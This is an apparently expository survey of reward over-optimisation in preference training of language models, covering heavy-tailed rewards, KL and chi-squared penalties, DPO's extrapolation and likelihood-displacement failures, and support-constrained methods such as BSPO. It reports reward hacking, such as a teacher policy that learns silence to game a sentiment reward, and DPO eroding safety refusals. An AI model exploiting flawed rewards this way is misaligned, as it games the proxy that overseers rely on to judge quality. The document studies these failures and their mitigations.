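Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a small enough KL guarantees that a flawed reward can do little damage. They prove that it doesn't if the reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The proof constructs a policy as follows:

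1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged.
3. Scale down the probability of all other responses to compensate.

A share c/t of responses now scores above t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL is approximately

(c/t) · ln((c/t)/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls to zero as t rises, however large c is. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where P(score > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where P(score > t) = e^(−t). The policies gain about 15 points with the heavy tail and about 10 with the exponential tail.

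| Threshold t | Responses above t | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 million | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats to raise the mean score by 10 points, whereas with the heavy tail an arbitrarily small divergence is enough. If the extreme scores are errors, the true quality then hardly changes, because almost all the responses are the same as before. In theory, a heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the constant Z in the KL-penalised optimum is infinite for every α, so the objective has no maximum.

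The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the second row, the reference model produces a response above the threshold once in a trillion attempts, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues also note that real scores are bounded because responses have a limited length, so the result matters only if scores can become very large.

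"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The paper also describes a search for strings that Starling overrated. Producing the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

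Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The order-2 divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so it responds to large density ratios as chi-squared does. However, part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better choice of divergence, because Zhang and colleagues gave every divergence the same weight and Rényi divergences of these orders are never smaller than KL.

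Light tails avoid the catastrophic result, but they don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper bound. Gold scores still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of quality.

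They give an example of such dependence. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a variance of 4, only on responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Its scores are unbiased at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores nearly all belong to these middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores never brings average quality above about 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the formula for the normal distribution gives 1.)

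### Closeness to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still act unlike people, because the reference model is usually a network trained to imitate them.

Suppose people never insult a customer, but the imitator does 1% of the time. Imitation training minimises the KL from the people to the imitator, which is only 0.01 nats here. If a policy copies the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite. This is the same problem as having an imperfectly estimated behaviour policy.

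Their main theorem describes how an optimiser could exploit this when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. Such an imitator assigns prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. When something happens for the first time, past data can't exclude the hypothesis that people will now start doing whatever maximises the reward. If that change takes 20 extra bits to describe, a policy that makes it stays within 20 · ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats of the imitator from then on, however long it runs. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

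The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour and the optimiser is capable enough to find it. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference model. They trained a policy to write a teacher's side of a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a small sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were, and the policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

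The policy, playing a teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, staying silent added very little KL divergence. A policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can always show a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the policy with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time.

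When the researchers lengthened the conversations under the same total KL budget, the silence was no less frequent, even though the KL per token was lower. They advise developers to monitor the total KL instead of the average per token. The experiment had only a few training runs and a crude reward, but it shows that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL with total variation, which they show is worse even with a perfect imitator. Their reference model would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people being imitated gives it, and would assign the remaining probability to asking for help. If a policy's KL divergence from this cautious imitator is within a given limit, then with high probability its KL divergence from the people is within the same limit.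 Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

### Better reward models and fresh comparisons

Another approach is to improve the reward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model needs to be accurate among the best responses, where an optimised policy ends up, so its average accuracy can be misleading.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply pessimism instead. Their reward model gives a range of possible scores for each response, and training uses the cautious score

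−α · ln(average of exp(−r/α)).

If a response is equally likely to deserve 0 or 4, its cautious score is 1.80 with α = 10, 0.68 with α = 1 and 0.07 with α = 0.1. A smaller α, and so a weaker KL penalty, makes the reward more cautious. The method depends on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment with several Q-networks suggests that this is hard to ensure.

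Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. This moves the reward model's data towards the policy, whereas the KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k. Going from one round to two therefore adds more than twice as much as going from three to four.

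Wolf and colleagues tested this with four rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the reference model worked best. After one round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and human judgements would cost money, unlike the simulated ones.

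### Which recent systems keep the penalty

Some projects no longer use the KL penalty, especially when the reward comes from a rule, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects from 2025, by Hu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that trained without it. Yu and colleagues argued that moving far from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as further examples, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several other projects that reported better performance without the penalty.

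These successes don't show that training on human preferences can do without the penalty, because a rule that checks answers doesn't extrapolate as a learned reward model does. Some developers also use the penalty to preserve the quality of the model's language. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, keeps a per-token penalty to prevent degraded language and lost formatting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without the penalty nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so training can erase other abilities.

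The KL penalty can be applied to only some tokens. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies it only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, where the reward contributes no gradient to the policy update. The same project also trains the model to imitate the answers it originally gave to general prompts.

Even with an automatic checker, a stronger KL penalty can reduce accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied checkers that accept some wrong answers, and in one setting a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the original model's mixture of correct answers and wrongly accepted ones. In such cases, the penalty helps only if training without it would have produced a worse mixture.

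## How direct preference optimisation can favour responses outside the data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on recorded comparisons, using a loss derived from the KL-penalised objective. Unlike training against a learned reward, it needs no separate reward model or steady supply of new responses. But its loss depends only on the responses that people compared, so it does not directly limit how much probability the model moves to other responses.

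### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

For a given prompt, the KL-penalised optimum is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/α)/Z. Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = α · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + α · ln Z.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people's preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the difference is

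m = α · [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))],

and DPO minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−m)) over the recorded pairs. This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with α · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. That quantity is the policy's *implicit reward*.

DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if its implicit reward is correct for every possible response. Many people treat the two as equivalent because of the derivation, but the data can only be used to check the implicit reward on responses that people compared. The KL term is also an average over responses sampled from the policy, which DPO does not generate.

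### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. People compared A with B and preferred A, while C never appears in the data. Both policies in the table make A 100 times as likely as B.

| | A, preferred | B, rejected | C, never compared | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Sound policy | 89.1% | 0.89% | 10% | 0.57 nats |
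| Runaway policy | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.899% | 2.29 nats |

With α = 0.1, m is 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 for both policies, so both have a loss of 0.49, down from 0.69 for the reference model. The runaway policy ranks the pair correctly but almost always answers with C. A KL penalty measured on the policies' own responses would be four times as large for the runaway policy.

The runaway policy's implicit reward for C is 8.4α higher than for A, and no comparison in the data contradicts this. A separate reward model could contain the same error, and KL-penalised training would then produce exactly the runaway policy. The KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than DPO. Which method does better depends largely on how each one's reward extrapolates to C.

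The DPO loss permits the runaway policy, but training does not necessarily produce it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent from the reference model would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 100 times as likely as B, A's probability would be 96.9% and C's only 2.2%.

A neural network shares its parameters among responses, so training it to favour one response over another also affects other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two weights. A short, a medium and a long answer each start with a third of the probability. The short answer's score is the first weight, the long answer's is the second, and the medium answer's is the average of the two. If people prefer the medium answer to the short one, training lowers the first weight and raises the second.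 By the time the medium answer is 100 times as likely as the short one, the long answer has 99% of the probability and the medium answer has fallen from 33% to 1%.

If people would like the long answer best, the policy now favours a better response than any in the data. Song and colleagues use the example to show that DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both compared responses. The loss would be the same if people disliked the long answer, but the training would then do harm.

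### Near-certain preferences

Azar and colleagues (2023) identified a different weakness, which concerns the compared responses themselves. If people always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The best policy then never produces B, however strong the KL penalty (restated in Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*).

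The penalty weakens well before preferences become certain. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, their rewards differ by ln 4, and with α = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. At 99%, the factor is about 10²⁰.

The argument assumes that one response in each pair is always preferred and that training continues until the model fits the data perfectly. Many datasets nearly meet the first condition because they have only one label per pair, so an 80% preference looks unanimous. A neural network may still learn a finite difference if similar pairs have conflicting labels. Developers also often train for only one *epoch* (one pass through the data), which stops well short of a perfect fit. As m grows, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so α affects the speed of training more than its end point.

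Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the difference a finite target. It minimises the square of

ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/τ,

where τ controls the strength of the constraint. This stops the difference from growing without limit, but it still uses only the compared responses. With 1/τ = ln 100, the sound and runaway policies both have an IPO loss of zero.

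### Optima outside the data

Fisch and colleagues prove that the DPO loss has minima that put nearly all the probability outside the data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however little.

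They argue that this is realistic because a language model has far more parameters than the data has comparisons. A large network can fit each pair separately. But with truly separate parameters, gradient descent from the reference model would move probability towards the preferred responses, as in the three-response example. The theorem therefore describes which solutions the loss allows, not which one a short training run will find.

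Fisch and colleagues' second model is more informative about training, because its responses share parameters. It gives each word a probability and ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely, and people prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The shared words cancel in the loss, so training directly raises only the probability of "cat" and lowers only that of "dog". By the time the preferred sentence is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, its own probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.56%, while that of "cat cat cat" has risen from 1.6% to 56%. A real language model uses word order, so it is less likely to fail this crudely, but it too can learn mainly from the differences between two similar responses.

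Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which DPO produces a response that KL-penalised training would never produce. According to Song and colleagues, this case requires deterministic preferences and puts no limit on the error in DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues therefore built a stronger counterexample, in which the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data.

In their example, the reference model produces A and B but never C. If DPO underestimates the rewards of A and B by a small amount e, their total probability is exp(−e/α), and C gets the rest. With α = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives C 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so the policy's score under the original objective is minus infinity.

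A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so real training doesn't meet this condition. The infinite penalty also exaggerates the damage when C has only a small share. But the calculation shows that a small error on the compared responses can free a noticeable amount of probability for others.

### Coverage for offline and online training

From this example, Song and colleagues derive different coverage requirements for DPO and reinforcement learning. Both bounds on the shortfall have the form of a coverage coefficient multiplied by the typical error of the reward on the data.

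For DPO, the coefficient is the largest density ratio that any policy can have. This condition, called *global coverage*, is unrealistic for text. A 200-token response with an average negative log-probability of 1 nat per token has a probability of e^(−200) under the reference model, so a policy that always gives this response has a density ratio of about 10⁸⁷.

For online training, only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model need to be considered, because the penalty keeps the trained policy there. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/α. The rewards must be bounded because a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would also make the KL penalty ineffective. Song and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no comparable limit, since its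 implicit reward can grow as large as the policy's probabilities allow.

The local requirement is weaker but can still be very demanding. With R = 1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which allows a policy to always give a response that the reference model produces once in 485 million attempts. Bounded rewards give much stronger protection when α is larger. In the three-response example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, C's probability can reach 99.96% at α = 0.1 but only 45% at α = 0.5.

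Brief training is not enough to keep a DPO-trained model close to its reference model. Song and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and after one epoch of DPO their KL divergences from the reference models were 45 and 69 nats.

### Falling probabilities in real models

Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which responses gain probability instead. The displacement is *benign* if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

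In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
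|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 96% to 27% | None |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 99% to 77% | None |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the gains in probability went mainly to other forms of the preferred token, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely.

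Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model scores tokens. The model has a vector for each token and gives a high probability to tokens whose vectors align with its internal representation of the prompt. DPO moves that representation along the difference between the vectors for the two compared tokens. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of that shared meaning. The remaining difference can align better with "Yes" than with "No".

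For longer responses, they used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two responses in each pair were. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity. The preferred responses' probabilities fell more at higher levels of similarity and rose at the lowest level. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

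Razin and colleagues then tested whether the effect could undermine safety training. They asked two chat models to answer each unsafe prompt twice and labelled refusals as preferable. Both models already refused so often that over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model ranked the responses in those pairs. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

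These experiments are strong evidence that DPO can go wrong without long training, many conflicting examples or complicated responses. But the safety dataset was narrow, and the responses in each pair were unusually similar. Training on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall in refusals. So did training on a separate dataset with more distinct responses, where the probability of preferred responses rose.

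### When the fall does harm

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall on test data as well as training data, and treated this as a threat to generalisation.

A fall in the probability of preferred responses does not always make a model worse. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, compared this probability with win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. As the probability fell during training, performance first improved and then declined. A model can therefore improve while the probability falls, but the moderate fall may not have caused the improvement, because the length of training changed at the same time.

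The probability of a single recorded response is also a poor guide to what the model will write. If the probability of a 200-token response falls from e^(−200) to e^(−220), the loss is negligible. Almost none of the model's responses match a response in the data exactly, either before or after training. The new responses may be worse than the preferred ones, and judging that requires samples from the model.

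### Imitation terms and limits on the fall

The most direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred responses a high probability. In the three-response example, the imitation loss −ln π(A) is 0.12 for the sound policy and 6.9 for the runaway one, so even a small weight on this loss separates the two. Fisch and colleagues instead add KL(π_ref‖π), which discourages the policy from dropping any response that the reference model gives. This divergence is 1.5 nats for the sound policy and 7.3 for the runaway one.

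An imitation term limits the probability of C here because A has a large share of the probability, and probabilities must add up to 1. In real text, a single response might have a probability of only e^(−200), and keeping it there leaves almost all the probability free for other responses. The term then works only if learning to imitate one response also makes similar good responses more likely.

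In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing the most similar pairs raised refusals more. Chen and colleagues found that a term strong enough to prevent any fall in the preferred responses' probability gave worse results than plain DPO. Their alternative adds

λ · max(0, ln(π_ref(y⁺)/π(y⁺)) − δ)

to the loss. With δ = 2, the preferred response can become about 7.4 times less likely before the penalty starts. This allows the moderate fall that accompanied better performance, but δ is another setting for the developer to choose.

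Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO with an imitation term doesn't generally have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is meant to match. Earlier proofs of such a guarantee assumed that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two of its policies. The policies that a neural network with a fixed structure can represent don't usually form a convex set.

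### Explicit rewards and fresh samples

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal brings back a reward model but not reinforcement learning. They fit an ordinary reward model, then train the policy so that the difference in its implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in their reward-model scores. Because these scores are finite, training does not push a rejected response's probability to zero. The reward model can also score pairs that nobody compared. In the three-response example, scoring one pair that contains C would fix C's probability relative to the other response in that pair, though the score might be wrong.

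The experiments on summarisation used datasets that varied in how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of comparisons. A separate reward model that tended to favour long summaries scored the results. Matching a learned reward beat DPO and IPO when the training data favoured short summaries or neither length, and an ensemble of reward models with different length biases did particularly well in those cases. The advantage was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where the ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. DPO with the added KL(π_ref‖π) term showed no advantage over the methods that matched a reward.

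Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss but add back the KL penalty that is lost in its derivation. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), estimates KL(π‖π_ref) from responses the policy generates during training, which need no labels. In the three-response example, the runaway policy would produce C almost every time, so the penalty would rise at once.

On the summarisation task with the smaller Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL of 27 nats, compared with 42.2% and 45 nats for DPO. With the larger model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL of 49 nats, compared with 44.4% and 69 nats for DPO. PPO still had higher win rates in earlier work with the same set-up. HyPO also did better than DPO on two chat benchmarks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, one of the two, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

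These results support checking the policy on its own responses, even without new human judgements. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues report that Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that losses like DPO's work best when combined with training on new responses. However, HyPO's penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it doesn't measure whether an unfamiliar response is good.

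### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues change the penalty from which the loss comes. They add a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. With z for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the combined penalty is the f-divergence with

f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z · ln z.

At the optimum, the reward equals α times the derivative of f, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The derivative is

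φ(z) = z + ln z.

Replacing ln z with φ(z) in the DPO loss gives *chi-squared preference optimisation*, or χPO. The method also clips very large differences in implicit reward. The KL term has to stay because the optimal policy under the chi-squared term alone can give a response zero probability, and that response's reward then can't be recovered from the policy.

The extra z has the most effect on responses that the policy has made more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, a KL penalty alone allows density ratios up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the combined penalty allows at most 11.

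Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem in which the reference policy gives a safe response half the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and all the others have a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 1 in 2,000 for each rare response, about 14% of datasets contain neither, and the learner may confuse their rewards. If it does, then with α = 0.05 the KL-penalised policy gives the rare response with zero reward about 96% of the time, whereas the χPO policy gives it 0.5% of the time. A KL penalty with α = 0.15 would also do fairly well here, choosing the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated construction to prove that sometimes no value of α works for DPO.

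Their main theorem gives χPO a single-policy guarantee. With n comparisons, its shortfall against any chosen policy is at most of the order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

C is that policy's average density ratio, R is the largest possible reward, V limits differences in implicit reward, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent and δ is the accepted probability of failure. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy among all those the network can represent. The guarantee for χPO assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the compared responses come from the reference model and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for preferences that don't fit any single reward, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to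 A.

The limit V matters because it applies to every response, including those that nobody compared, while in practice the clipping acts only on compared pairs. In the three-response example with α = 0.1, the χPO loss is 0.42 for the sound policy and 0.49 for the runaway one, because the extra term lowers the loss when A's own probability is high. But a runaway policy that made A about 710 times as likely as B would match the sound policy's loss. The change in the loss therefore doesn't exclude runaway policies without the theorem's other assumptions.

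The bound is also loose for large rewards. With R = 3, the factor e^(2R) is about 400, so the number of comparisons required grows by a factor of about 160,000. The best α depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same summarisation task, using a Pythia model with about a billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

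| α | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of α = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO was smaller than the variation between runs. χPO's advantage grew with longer training or a weaker penalty. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same α, since χPO adds a further penalty and stayed closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

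*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to comparisons with private or corrupted labels. It relies on the same theoretical contrast between χPO and DPO, so it adds little independent evidence about how the two compare in large language models.

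## Support constraints for language models

Most of the language model methods described so far limit how far the model's probabilities can move. A support constraint would instead forbid responses unlike those in the reward model's training data and let the model choose freely among the rest. This is attractive for preference training because the reward model's scores should be most reliable for the allowed responses. But it requires a new definition of support, because the definitions that work for robots and gridworlds do not work for text.

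### Thresholds for text

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The *softmax* function converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite response therefore has a positive probability, so an exact support constraint doesn't rule out any of them.

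A threshold on the probability of the whole response doesn't help, because that probability shrinks with every token. If a model gives each token of a fluent 200-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. A response of five odd tokens, each with a probability of 0.02, has a probability of about 32 in ten billion. Any threshold between the two would reject the fluent response and admit the odd one.

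Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes the effect of length, but it can hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose a 200-token response has a geometric mean token probability of 0.90. If one token is changed to one with a probability of one in a million, perhaps turning a safe dose of a drug into a dangerous one, the mean falls only to 0.84. A harmless response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 would score lower.

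A threshold on each token excludes the wrong dose. It also fits the earlier definitions if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. But a response can pass at every token and still be unlike anything in the data. Suppose the recorded responses compliment the reader after 5% of their sentences, independently each time. A response with a compliment after all 20 of its sentences passes a threshold of 1%, yet it would occur about once in 10²⁶ responses. A reward model that slightly overrates compliments will have had no such case in its training data.

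A per-token threshold is a very loose limit on the whole response. A threshold of ε allows a KL divergence of up to ln(1/ε) per token. With ε = 0.0001, that is 9.2 nats per token, or about 1,840 nats over 200 tokens. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues found that a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation was enough for harmful changes.

### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a per-token threshold in behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Its behaviour policy β is the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. In the earlier example, tables were fairly common in the reference model's responses but almost absent from the compared responses. A KL penalty hardly discourages tables, while BSPO would treat the token that opens a table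 as unsupported.

In the theory, a token is supported if β(a|s) > 0. In practice, β comes from a network and is always positive, so Dai and colleagues require β(a|s) to exceed 0.0001. One unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported.

They estimate β with the reward model itself. A standard reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a score instead of next-token probabilities. Their version, ScoreLM, keeps the next-token layer and adds a second layer for the score. It minimises

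ranking loss on the comparisons + 0.01 · average of −ln β(token).

ScoreLM ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as standard reward models did, and the second output adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

One experiment tested whether support indicates where the reward model is reliable, using responses from three runs of ordinary PPO. Each response was paired with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy reward model ranked the two responses the same way as a larger "gold" model in 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, but in only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses rose during training.

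The difference is large, but support may not be its only cause. Unsupported responses are more common late in training, when the policy has had more time to find the proxy's mistakes. They are probably also longer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, 18% of 200-token responses would contain such a token, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length.

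### The modified Bellman backup

Treating each token as an action brings back the Q-function and the Bellman backup, which are absent when a whole response counts as one action. BSPO changes the target for unsupported tokens:

- if β(a|s) > 0, target = r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π
- otherwise, target = Q_min

Q_min is the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, so no policy could do worse. It also lowers the value of earlier tokens that lead to unsupported ones. Suppose that after a supported token, the policy picks an unsupported token 20% of the time. If the supported continuations have a value of 5, Q_min is −15 and there is no discounting, the first token has a value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−15) = 1. Its value returns to 5 once the policy stops picking the unsupported token.

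Dai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Repeated backups converge to a single set of values, in which supported tokens never have more than their ordinary value, and have exactly that value if the policy stays inside the support. A KL penalty lacks this property because it also lowers the objective for good responses that the reference model seldom gives. Dai and colleagues also prove that if every round updates the policy to choose the highest-valued token in each state, the policy improves until it is the best one within the support.

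"Best" here means best according to the learned reward. That reward was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses, and the theorem does not rule out a policy that exploits those errors. The constraint addresses extrapolation to unfamiliar tokens, which is only one source of over-optimisation.

The practical algorithm also penalises unsupported tokens less than the theory does. PPO scores a token by a weighted average of the predicted values at later points in the response, and the prediction immediately after the token, where BSPO applies its penalty, has a weight of only 1 − λ. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, and with no discounting and a minimum value of −15, as in the experiments, a single unsupported token that leads to a response scoring 8 is valued at 0.05 × (−15) + 0.95 × 8 = 6.85. This is still higher than the value of a supported alternative that scores 5. A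 run of unsupported tokens lowers the value far more, so the algorithm should discourage sustained departures from the data better than isolated ones. The published pseudo-code also retains a KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues regard as compatible with their method.

### BSPO against other methods

The main experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design for studying over-optimisation. Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy started from Alpaca-7B, an older open model. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that keeps the proxy reward below a set limit, and two methods that combine four reward models.

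BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold and proxy rewards rose together, while most of the other methods over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose steeply under the older methods but stayed low under BSPO. When Dai and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise closer to the initial model, while BSPO kept improving farther from it. This result bears most directly on the choice between the two constraints, but the paper presents it only as curves, without figures for the size of the difference.

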